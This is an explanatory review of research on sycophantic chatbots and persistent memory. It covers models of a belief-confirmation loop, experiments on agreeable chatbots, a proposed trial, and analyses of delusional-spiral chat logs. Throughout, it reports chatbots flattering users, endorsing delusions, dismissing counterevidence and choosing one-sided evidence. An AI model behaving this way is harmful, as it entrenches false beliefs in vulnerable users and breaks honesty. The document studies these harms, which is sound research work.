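|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.324 | +0.405 | Opposite directions |
| 40% | −0.081 | +0.405 | Opposite directions |
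| 60% | +0.081 | +0.405 | 5 times as large |
| 90% | +0.324 | +0.405 | 1.25 times as large |

Memory therefore has the most effect when the user is unsure. If she starts out 60% confident in the false belief, a chatbot with memory takes her past 99% in eleven replies. Without memory, she has about a 26% chance of becoming sure of the truth instead. Once she is near 90%, that chance is below one in a thousand, so switching memory off would be too late to help.

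Memory makes the largest difference for a user who is recovering from a false belief. Suppose the friend's explanation has lowered her confidence in the suspicion to 40%. A flattering chatbot without memory will tend to help her drop it, because she mostly voices doubt. A chatbot that supports the old note will raise her confidence again, and thirteen replies would take it past 99%.

The same calculation can be applied to the four groups from the first section. At 60%, an impartial chatbot shifts the user's log-odds by −0.081 per reply, with or without the note. Agreement alone changes the shift to +0.081. Agreement and memory together would also give +0.081 if their effects added, but they give +0.405, as the strongest of the three claims predicts. The illustration guarantees this extra effect because it assumes that memory acts only by directing the chatbot's agreement. The rough test on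 a real model, using Bensal and colleagues' figures, found no such effect.

Memory makes an even clearer difference with a truthful chatbot. Without memory, the truthful flatterer strengthens the suspicion on average only when the user is already more than 71% convinced. If it always looked for true facts that support the note in its memory, it would strengthen the suspicion at any level of conviction, and would take a naive user from 50% to 99% in about 43 replies on average.

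### When the illustration overstates the effect

The fivefold difference depends on the user voicing her doubts as often as she feels them. If she were 60% sure but always voiced the view she thought more likely, both chatbots would always support her suspicion, and memory would add nothing until her confidence fell below 50%. People who open a chatbot because they are worried may well behave more like this. Researchers could use chat logs to measure how often users with a false belief express doubt about it, which would be a better guide to the importance of memory than how often they mention the belief.

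The illustration also assumes that the note always decides the reply, whatever the user's latest message says. In MIST, GPT-5.2 with Mem0's notes switched to the user's moral answers 41% of the time. If a note decided that share of replies and the user's latest message decided the rest, the expected shift at 60% would be about 2.6 times as large with memory as without it. This is only a rough guide, because switching an answer on a test isn't the same as supporting a suspicion.

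Real chatbots also retain more than the one without memory, because of model self-consistency. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that in real chat logs a chatbot's own earlier messages influenced it more than the user's did. If a user changes her mind halfway through a chat, the chatbot may therefore keep supporting her old view, even with persistent memory off. The contrast in the table applies best to the start of a new chat, when a chatbot without memory has no earlier messages to be consistent with.

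For a warned user, however, the illustration may understate the harm. She knows the chatbot tends to agree with her, so she gives full weight to a reply that contradicts her. If she says it was probably the friend and the chatbot brings up evidence of snooping, she will take this as a rare honest answer, even though the chatbot is agreeing with something she said three weeks ago. She will also conclude that the chatbot is less sycophantic than she had thought. A warning that chatbots agree with users would also need to cover the possibility that they are agreeing with what users used to believe.

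### How sycophantic real chatbots are

Chandra and colleagues give 50% to 70% as an order-of-magnitude estimate of π for leading models. Their source is SycEval, a test in which a challenger disputes a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. *FIGS* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, points out that SycEval counts any change in correctness as sycophancy, even from wrong to right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that SycEval's overall rate was 58.2%, but models went from right to wrong in only 14.7% of cases.

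Neither number measures π, since a model can give in to pressure and happen to end up right, but the choice between them greatly changes the result. At π = 0.6, the average reply strengthens a naive user's false belief once she is more than about 57% sure of it. At π = 0.147, the average reply moves her towards the truth however sure she is, and she will spiral only through bad luck. Even a chatbot that supported the stored note in 14.7% of its replies, and was otherwise impartial, would do slightly more good than harm on average, though above one reply in six the harm would outweigh the good.

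A single fixed rate of sycophancy is also a simplification. Ghosh and colleagues, in their own work on the model, describe an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic when the user is satisfied, and the spiral speeds up.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

The user in the model learns only from the chatbot. One strong piece of outside evidence could undo most of the damage. If her account's access logs showed a pattern 100 times as likely when nobody is snooping as when someone is, seeing them would lower her confidence that someone is snooping from 99.2% to 56%. But she may never look at them, because someone who is 99% sure has little reason to check.

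Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add outside evidence to a related model, along with something that Chandra and colleagues leave out: a tendency for the user to drift back to her usual view between replies. Her belief changes at a rate that depends on this drift and on a feedback strength, a, which combines the chatbot's flattery with her liking for it. In the symmetric case, with no outside evidence:

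dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

Here H is the log-odds of the false belief, not the yes-or-no question, and r sets how strongly she drifts back. The belief fades to 50% if a is below 2r, and settles at high certainty in one direction or the other if a is above 2r. Strong enough outside evidence can still reverse a settled belief.

A stored note could sustain a belief even below that threshold, without any spiral. Suppose that 2r is 1 and a is 0.9, so flattery alone is too weak to keep the suspicion going. If the chatbot echoes a note saved when the user's log-odds were 1 (a conviction of 73%) instead of her current view, the term aH becomes a constant 0.9. Her belief then settles at about 69% rather than fading to 50%. This is again an illustration, not a result from the paper.

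The model also leaves out other people. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, simulated a network whose members talk both to chatbots and to one another, and found that a few well-connected people who learned the truth could lead the rest to give up a false belief. Those people are programmed to ignore everyone else and move steadily towards the truth, so much of the recovery is built into the simulation. Still, the result is another reason to expect larger effects in isolated users.

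### More than two possible answers

A suspicion like the user's has many rival explanations, including the friend, a coincidence and something she said herself and forgot. Batista and Griffiths analyse a version with any number of hypotheses. Their chatbot generates examples as if the hypothesis the user has just stated were true, rather than picking the most flattering evidence. She takes these examples as a fair sample of the world.

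They prove that this leaves the average belief across users unchanged, even as individual users grow more certain. With the numbers from the yes-or-no model, a user at 60% has a 52% chance of a reply that raises her to 69% and a 48% chance of one that lowers her to 50%, which averages 60%. If 100 such users kept talking, about 60 would end up sure of the false belief and 40 sure of the truth. An evaluator looking only at the group's average conviction would conclude that the chatbot had no effect. If a stored note fixed the hypothesis at snooping, all 100 would eventually become sure of the false belief.

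### Sufficient but of unknown frequency

Chandra and colleagues show that a sycophantic chatbot's agreement can make a user nearly certain of something false, even if she has no mental illness, confirmation bias or faulty reasoning, provided that she takes its replies as fair evidence. In Dohnány and colleagues' simulation, a language model played the user, and some quirk of that model may have influenced the result. Chandra and colleagues use equations instead, so readers can see every assumption and change it.

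The researchers also describe their ideal user as an upper bound on how well people could resist, and The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* reports that real people should do worse. That doesn't follow for the naive user, who reasons perfectly from a false assumption. Because perfect updating is a disadvantage when the evidence is bad, someone who reasons less well could easily be safer, for example by losing interest after repeated agreement or never taking the chatbot seriously.

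The same article notes that we can't use the model to estimate how often spirals happen in real life. Chandra and colleagues describe the likelihoods of 2/5 and 3/5, which make each reply worth a factor of 1.5, as arbitrary choices that they thought plausible. If a real user gave each agreeing reply a factor of 1.05, she would need 95 net confirmations, rather than 12, to get from 50% to 99%.

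## Testing whether agreement makes people more certain

How much a chatbot's agreement changes a person's beliefs depends on how much weight the person gives it, and only experiments with people can measure that. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, some found that agreeable chatbots made people more certain, while others found no effect or that they made people less certain. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared agreement with different things.

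### Guessing a rule from examples

Alongside their mathematical analysis, Batista and Griffiths ran an experiment based on a classic puzzle. They showed 557 participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind the sequence. A natural guess is "numbers that go up by two", but the actual rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants guessed three times, with a new example from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 before the second and third guesses. Each time, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The results depended on how the chatbot chose its examples:

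| Choice of examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's ordinary behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw unbiased examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. An example such as 8, 10, 12 is accurate, but it fits both the real rule and the narrower guess, so it can't reveal the mistake the way 2, 8, 14 can. A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise their thinking but not how to choose examples, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the flattery.

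People who used the ordinary chatbot ended up more confident than people given random examples, by nearly two standard deviations, a very large difference for a psychology experiment. Most of the difference arose because the random examples lowered confidence. The ordinary chatbot raised confidence by only about 5 points, so it maintained beliefs more than it strengthened them, preserving confidence that better evidence would have reduced.

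Participants rated their confidence in whatever guess they held at the time, so the ratings don't show how confidence in a single belief changed. Final ratings were also missing for 16.1% of those who saw random examples but only 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their guess. The missing ratings can't explain the difference in confidence between the groups, though. If everyone with a missing rating had stayed as confident as before, the random group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points.

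### Political opinions and personal quarrels

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied opinions that people already held, in three experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, another with one that questioned them, and a third with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their position and their certainty before and after the conversation.

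The affirming chatbot made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning one made them less so. A second experiment extended the test to GPT-5 and to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third separated facts from validation. One-sided facts caused the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants also considered the affirming chatbot unbiased and the questioning one highly biased. This is much the same mistake that the naive user makes in Chandra and colleagues' model by treating a flatterer's replies as impartial.

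Political opinions rest partly on values, so becoming more certain of one isn't the same as becoming more certain of something false. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels, which are closer to the case of the user who suspects her colleagues. In two of their experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In a third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

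Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how right they had been. Those who got the agreeable reply rated themselves 2.07 and 1.55 points higher in the two imagined disputes, and 1.03 points higher in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disagreeing one.

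Telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but did not change its effect on their judgment. Agreement had a larger effect on those who saw the adviser as objective. People also rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return for similar advice.

The 1.03-point difference could come from agreement raising people's confidence, from the other chatbot's condemnation lowering it, or from both. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

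### Comparing agreement with neutrality or no chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a neutral chatbot by generating ordinary replies and then removing any validating language in a second step. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to this chatbot, an agreeable one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about possibly unwise things they were doing or considering, such as ending a friendship.

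People with the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. Their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. Much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproving chatbot.

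The three-week study still isn't a good test of the confirmation loop. Participants chose from 16 topics and the chatbot forgot each conversation, so the study didn't follow what happens when a chatbot repeatedly agrees with the same belief. It did find that, compared with the neutral group, the agreeable group became more inclined to seek advice from the chatbot rather than from friends and family (0.19 standard deviations) and less satisfied with their social lives (0.20). The shift in where people seek advice matters to the isolation theory because friends can offer evidence against a false belief.

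Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to save or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes before choosing.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning, but it brought people's choices closer together. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart, and talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, so that 77% of its considerations were supportive, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. They also surveyed 249 researchers,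 82% of whom had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

Participants also became more confident that they had chosen well, even as the chatbot moved them away from their first idea. A general question about confidence would therefore have been misleading about their original view. Participants liked the more sycophantic version slightly less, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that 54.6% of people preferred an agreeable chatbot to a neutral or challenging one. Both results can be true if people like about as much agreement as chatbots already provide.

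These decisions were new to the participants, who had only just begun to lean one way. Someone who has worried about her colleagues for months has a much firmer belief and probably interprets the chatbot's reply in light of it.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can weaken a firm belief comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for three rounds, while a comparison group talked to it about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. Someone who started at 80 out of 100 would drop to 64 and still lean towards the theory.

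Later experiments tested why this worked. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions and found that factual evidence was essential. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o argued for or against theories that people were unsure about, it raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it.

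Most of these results have the same explanation: people move towards the evidence the chatbot gives them. GPT-5.1 gave people examples that fitted their guesses, and they stayed confident. Rathje and colleagues' affirming chatbot gave facts that supported people's views, and their attitudes hardened. In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot gave facts against people's beliefs, and belief fell. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gave facts on both sides, and people moved towards the middle, going further when it raised more opposing points. Of that study's three measures of sycophancy, flattery was the worst predictor of the effect on choices.

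The quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied fit less well, because the chatbots mainly judged the user. But replies that agreed with the user were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is also a way of leaving out evidence.

If this is right, a chatbot that tells the user her worry is understandable and then gives the friend's explanation should do her little harm. One that coolly lists signs of snooping would do more. It also suggests a limit to debunking, because a model has plenty of information about the moon landing but none about who has access to her messages. It can offer her other explanations but few facts.

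The two kinds of experiment also followed people for different lengths of time. An argument against a conspiracy theory can still have an effect two months later. The experiments on puzzles, politics and quarrels measured certainty right after the conversation, so the boost from an agreeable chatbot might disappear within a day.

### Trials that lasted longer or varied memory

A few trials have lasted for days or weeks, and some of them varied what the chatbot remembered. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, received a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and remembered nothing for a third. Memory did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more impossible suggestions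 from it. In a further analysis, people whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions (0.17 standard deviations), but this could be due to chance because the researchers did not correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that varied the chatbot's access to earlier chats and how strongly it sought a relationship. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, personalisation did not affect users' social and emotional health but made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend and as conscious. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) gave a stress-management chatbot a memory of data from wearable devices. Users of this version were more likely to praise its personal touch and less likely to doubt that it understood them.

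Other long trials left memory out. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that varied the chatbot's voice and the type of conversation, and measured emotional dependence. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) followed people for a month after a single session, but it measured distress.

None of these trials varied persistent memory and also measured how strongly people held a false belief, and as of December 2026 no other published experiment appears to have done so. The evidence that memory makes models more agreeable comes from tests without human participants. Most of the evidence that agreement makes people more certain comes from single conversations.

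### Designing the missing trial

The missing trial would use the four groups from the first section, with either an agreeable or an even-handed chatbot and memory either on or off. It would need to last several weeks so that the chatbot could bring up a stored belief repeatedly.

The belief should be false, harmless and already in place, since the question is what maintains it. Researchers could recruit people who are fairly sure of a common myth, such as the idea that we use only a tenth of our brains. But stored notes rarely change a model's answer to a question it can already answer correctly, so a test that used only a myth might miss the effect of memory. Researchers could also test a second belief, using a story written for the trial in which participants come to suspect a fictional office worker of reading other people's messages. The character would be innocent, but the chatbot would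 not be given that information.

Participants might have a dozen unscripted conversations over three weeks. In some, they would discuss the belief directly. In others, they would ask for help with a related task, such as drafting an email from one of the characters, so the memory system could bring up the suspicion unprompted.

Earlier studies suggest two checks. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, the memory group was less willing to take the chatbot's advice after the first session, before there was anything to remember, probably because its chatbot had extra instructions about personalising replies. In the new trial, the chatbots with and without memory should have the same instructions. The researchers should also confirm that participants can tell the agreeable chatbot from the even-handed one, since people often read neutral replies as approval. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides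 a questionnaire for this, on which deliberately sycophantic chatbots scored 2.32 standard deviations higher than less sycophantic ones.

The main measurement would come about four weeks after the last conversation, so that any brief boost in certainty has time to fade. In a separate survey, each person would rate how sure she is of the belief from 0 to 100, then see strong evidence against it and rate it again. The first rating would measure conviction, and the second would give some idea of fixedness.

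### How many people it would need

The trial has to detect whether agreement and memory together do more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra effect is:

E = (both − memory only) − (agreement only − neither)

Each term is a group's average conviction. If each group has n people and individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ, each average has a variance of σ²/n. E combines four averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n. To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of size δ, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the trial needs:

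n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. For an extra effect of 0.3 standard deviations, n is about 350 people per group, or 1,400 in all. Detecting a difference of the same size between two groups would take about 175 people in each.

In the invented example from the first section, the group with both features averaged 60 instead of the 51 expected from simple addition. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, this 9-point difference is 0.3 standard deviations.

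The extra effect may be smaller than 0.3. Ibrahim and colleagues found effects of agreement of only about 0.2 over three weeks, and an interaction between two features is often smaller than the effect of either one. Detecting an extra effect of 0.2 would take about 785 people per group, or more than 3,100 in all. The researchers could reduce the number of people needed by measuring conviction at the start and adjusting for it. If people's first and last ratings correlated at 0.6, the adjustment would remove 36% of the variance, and the trial for an effect of 0.3 would need about 900 people instead of 1,400.

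Researchers would also have to recruit extra people to allow for drop-out. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 85% of participants completed a 21-day trial, and 86% of those answered another survey four weeks later. With the same losses, a trial that doesn't adjust for participants' first ratings and needs 1,400 people at the end would have to start with about 1,900.

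### Drop-out, ethics and what people tell the chatbot

Drop-out could also bias the result. Because people tend to prefer agreement, those with the even-handed chatbot may be more likely to leave, especially if they are very sure of the false belief and resent having it questioned. The people left in that group would then be less convinced on average, making agreement look more harmful than it was. Ibrahim and colleagues lost 15.7% of the participants who used a chatbot but found no significant difference in drop-out between groups. A future trial should still invite everyone to the final survey, including those who stopped using the chatbot.

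The false belief must be harmless, because some participants would spend weeks with a chatbot that encourages it, and the researchers couldn't correct it until after the final survey. Cheng and colleagues kept to low-stakes quarrels and told everyone afterwards that the chatbot's opinion had been part of the experiment. Akbulut and colleagues also debriefed people who had dropped out. In their pilot study, they noticed the chatbot making conversations more emotional and changed its instructions before the main trial. A debriefing should explain the trial and present the evidence against the belief. In the 2026 experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, a corrective conversation reversed the beliefs that the chatbot had created.

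Researchers would probably exclude people with a history of psychosis, because even a harmless story about snooping might be risky for them. The trial could then show whether agreement and memory sustain ordinary false beliefs, but its results might not apply to delusions.

Measuring participants' conviction from their messages to the chatbot could give the wrong answer, although it would cost less than using surveys. Some people may state a belief more boldly to a chatbot that agrees with them, or soften it to avoid an argument with one that doesn't. With memory on, a user also has less need to repeat a suspicion she has already mentioned, so she might seem to be losing interest in it while remaining just as sure of it. Akbulut and colleagues found a similar mismatch between messages and self-reports when they studied how much people revealed about themselves. The number of personal details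 in participants' messages rose faster with memory on, but their own ratings of how much they had disclosed were no different.

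## Looking for the loop in real conversations

Nobody has run such a trial, but some people have talked to a chatbot about the same false belief for months and kept the transcripts. If the confirmation loop operates, the transcripts should contain a pattern in which the user states the belief, the chatbot endorses it, and the user then states it more often than they otherwise would have. This effect is hard to establish because the transcripts can't show how often the same user would have stated the belief to a different chatbot.

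### Turning messages into data

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who reported that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some participants came through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, the support group whose case count appears in the first section.

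The researchers wrote definitions for 28 yes-or-no labels, called codes. A message counts as delusional if it sincerely endorses something impossible or extremely implausible, so fiction, jokes and widely held beliefs such as astrology don't count. A user's suspicion that colleagues are reading their messages might not count either, because this does sometimes happen. The results therefore apply mainly to more implausible beliefs, such as a user's belief that they have invented faster-than-light travel.

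The researchers had too many messages to label by hand, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each code, the model read a message and the three before it, then scored from 0 to 10 how well the message fit the code. The researchers counted a message as a match if it scored at least 7 for most codes and at least 9 for the rest.

They then checked the model's labels on 560 messages. For each code, they took ten messages the model had marked as matches and ten at random, and three people labelled each one without seeing the model's answer. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between the model and the human majority, which is moderate to substantial agreement.

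Most of the model's errors were false positives. Among the 280 random messages, it found 49 matches and the human majority found only 25, so the rates in the study are probably too high. The model's reliability also varied by code. The human majority agreed in 9 of the 12 cases where the model labeled a chatbot message as endorsing a delusion, but in only 4 of the 13 where it labeled one as attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas.

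### What the 19 logs contain

These are the average rates across participants for the codes most relevant to the loop:

| Code | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot dismisses counterevidence | 2.7% of chatbot messages |
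| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages |

More than 70% of chatbot messages had at least one sign of sycophancy, according to the paper's results, although its introduction puts the figure above 80%. Both figures overstate how often the chatbots agreed at the expense of accuracy, because the codes include ordinary encouragement and summaries of what the user said. More than 45% of all messages had signs of delusion, but that category is also broad and includes any message with mystical themes. The 29.4% rate is a better measure of the loop's second link, in which the model agrees with a false belief.

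In one log, a user discussing AI sentience with the chatbot brought it articles and accounts from people they knew as counterevidence, and the chatbot dismissed them. We would expect this if a chatbot were maintaining a user's belief. However, the code for dismissing counterevidence is almost untested, because neither the model nor the human majority found an example in the 20 messages that the researchers checked for it.

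The rates also can't show that sycophancy caused the delusions. The researchers excluded logs with no evidence of delusions and had no comparison group, so chatbots may be just as sycophantic with people who come to no harm. Two participants sent or received 48% of all the messages, so averages across participants are more informative here than totals.

Moore and colleagues also examined which kinds of messages tended to follow others. After a user expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages as it was on average across all the logs. But some conversations were romantic throughout, so this increase could partly reflect a shared theme rather than one side influencing the other. To separate the two, an analysis has to account for what each side was already saying.

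### Four paths of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Ashish Mehta and colleagues, attempts this with logs from the same 19 people. It records only whether each message endorses a delusion, then estimates how strongly earlier delusional messages predict later ones along four paths: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, from the user to her own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own later messages (model self-consistency).

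For a user's message, the model is:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the influence built up from the chatbot's messages, and z₂ is the influence built up from her own. Each β is the strength of a path. The chatbot's messages have an equation of the same form. Each z changes once per turn:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

The term u is the number of delusional messages that have arrived along that path since the last turn, and λ is the rate of decay. A turn is one message from whichever side is being influenced. The half-life, ln 2 / λ, is the number of turns it takes for half of a message's influence to disappear.

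The two middle columns of the table give the factor by which a single delusional message multiplies the odds of another, calculated from these equations. The last column gives the average influence that built up in the logs, in log-odds.

| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life (turns) | Odds at next turn | Odds at fifth turn | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.0 | 0.38 |
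| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.0 | 0.24 |
| User to herself | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.3 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.4 | 1.09 |

At the average baseline, a user's message has about a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion. One delusional reply from the chatbot raises the chance to about 8% for the user's next message, but it falls almost back to 5% by the third. A delusional message from the user has a larger immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect fades even faster.

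To test whether the chatbot influences the user, Mehta and colleagues removed that influence from the model and fitted it again. The two-way model fitted much better than the one-way version, with a chi-square statistic of 2,988 where chance alone would give about 3. This is consistent with the two-way amplification that Dohnány and colleagues proposed. But with more than 180,000 user messages, the test would detect even a weak influence. On average, the two-way model gave only about 0.8% more probability to the label each message received.

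The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This influence decayed slowly enough to add up over successive messages, and for about a quarter of chatbot messages, it raised the odds of the message being delusional more than sevenfold. The chatbot's influence on the user was that strong in fewer than 1% of user messages.

If every chatbot message so far in a long conversation has endorsed a delusion, the equations imply that those messages would raise the chance of the chatbot's next message doing so from about 7% to about 80%. They would raise the chance for the user's next message only from about 5% to 11%, before counting the influence of her own earlier messages. Making the chatbot less responsive to the user's latest message would therefore leave the largest source of delusional replies, the chatbot's own earlier messages, untouched.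 Starting a new chat should remove that source, unless something carries the old conversation over.

### Why prediction is not proof

The comparison with the one-way model uses an idea from the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if the first's past improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. Here, the chatbot's delusional messages Granger-cause the user's because they help to predict what she writes next, even when the model already includes what she has written.

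This is better evidence than a simple correlation, because causes come before their effects. But a third factor can produce the same pattern. If a conversation moves from work emails to a theory of telepathy, both sides will probably write more delusional messages for a while, whichever of them is influencing the other. Events outside the conversation could matter too. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who described such spirals, and their accounts included lost sleep, financial losses and strained relationships. We usually can't tell from the logs when these problems began or whether they made a belief worse.

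Errors in the labels could also make the chatbot appear to influence the user. Gemini missed about a fifth of the user messages that the human majority considered delusional. If a user hints at a belief and Gemini misses the hint, but the chatbot then states the belief openly, the belief will seem to have come from the chatbot first. The chatbot's message will then predict the user's next delusional message, even if the user would have written it anyway.

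Another problem is that Gemini read the three previous messages before labelling each one, so the chatbot's words could affect how it labelled the user's. For example, it might label "that makes sense" as delusional after one reply and harmless after another. This would exaggerate the chatbot's influence on the user's next message, where most of the estimated effect occurs. Researchers could check for this by labelling a sample of user messages without the context.

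Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors could explain their results, and note that an experiment designed to prolong someone's delusions would be unethical. They also did not model the effect of replies that challenged a delusion, so the results don't show how much a better reply would have helped. The labels do not measure conviction, which may not change when a user stops mentioning a belief.

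### What the logs leave out about memory

An influence with a half-life of less than one turn can't carry a belief from Monday evening to a conversation three weeks later. The model also doesn't cover how a belief survives that gap, because it resets all accumulated influence to zero at the start of each conversation. If a user opens every new chat by restating her delusion, the restatement can only count as part of her baseline. The results are therefore evidence about a loop within a conversation. They don't test the third and fourth links, in which memory stores the belief and brings it back.

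The data would make those links hard to test. Exported ChatGPT logs can include messages hidden from the user, usually from the system, its tools or the context it supplies. Moore and colleagues left these out, although they note that hidden messages can influence the visible reply. These messages could include a stored note, if the export includes it at all. The paper describes each participant's logs by file type, model and date, but not by memory settings.

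The missing settings also complicate the finding about self-consistency. If the software adds the note "Colleagues read her private messages" to every prompt in a conversation, each reply becomes somewhat more likely to endorse that suspicion. The statistical model has no term for the note, so its estimate of how much the chatbot's earlier messages influence later ones would include at least part of the note's effect. Some of what looks like self-consistency could therefore be the effect of persistent memory, which starting a new chat would not remove.

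Long conversations can keep a delusion going without persistent memory. Five participants submitted only one conversation each, and the longest had 1,302 messages. Other participants carried information between conversations by hand, which switching off the built-in memory would not have stopped. One asked the chatbot to write a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into several new chats, revising it as they went.

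Researchers could still use the existing logs to study memory. Eleven of them span 346 to 1,006 days, so some probably include conversations from before and after April 2025, when ChatGPT began drawing on past chats for paying users. Researchers could look at the first few replies in each new chat and count how often the chatbot mentioned an old belief before the user did. They could then compare what users wrote after these reminders with what they wrote in chats without any. Any change after April 2025 might also be due to changes in the models, but an unprompted reminder would at least be direct evidence of the fourth link.

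### How rare severe cases are

A study of people who report harm can't show how common the harm is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It assessed them for "reality distortion potential", which it rated as severe if Claude confirmed a delusional belief or gave the user fabricated information.

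They found severe potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In about 1 in 2,100 (0.048%), the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, for example because they had acted on it. The second figure may be too low, because people often act on a belief without returning to tell the chatbot.

The classifier was also imprecise. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so it could rate a moderate case as severe and still count as close. The classifier was also Claude, judging Claude's own conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn that the rates are not precise estimates and that the summaries of groups of conversations did not always match the transcripts.

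The risk varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up around 40% of use, which lowers the average, so a user asking about her colleagues is probably at higher than average risk.

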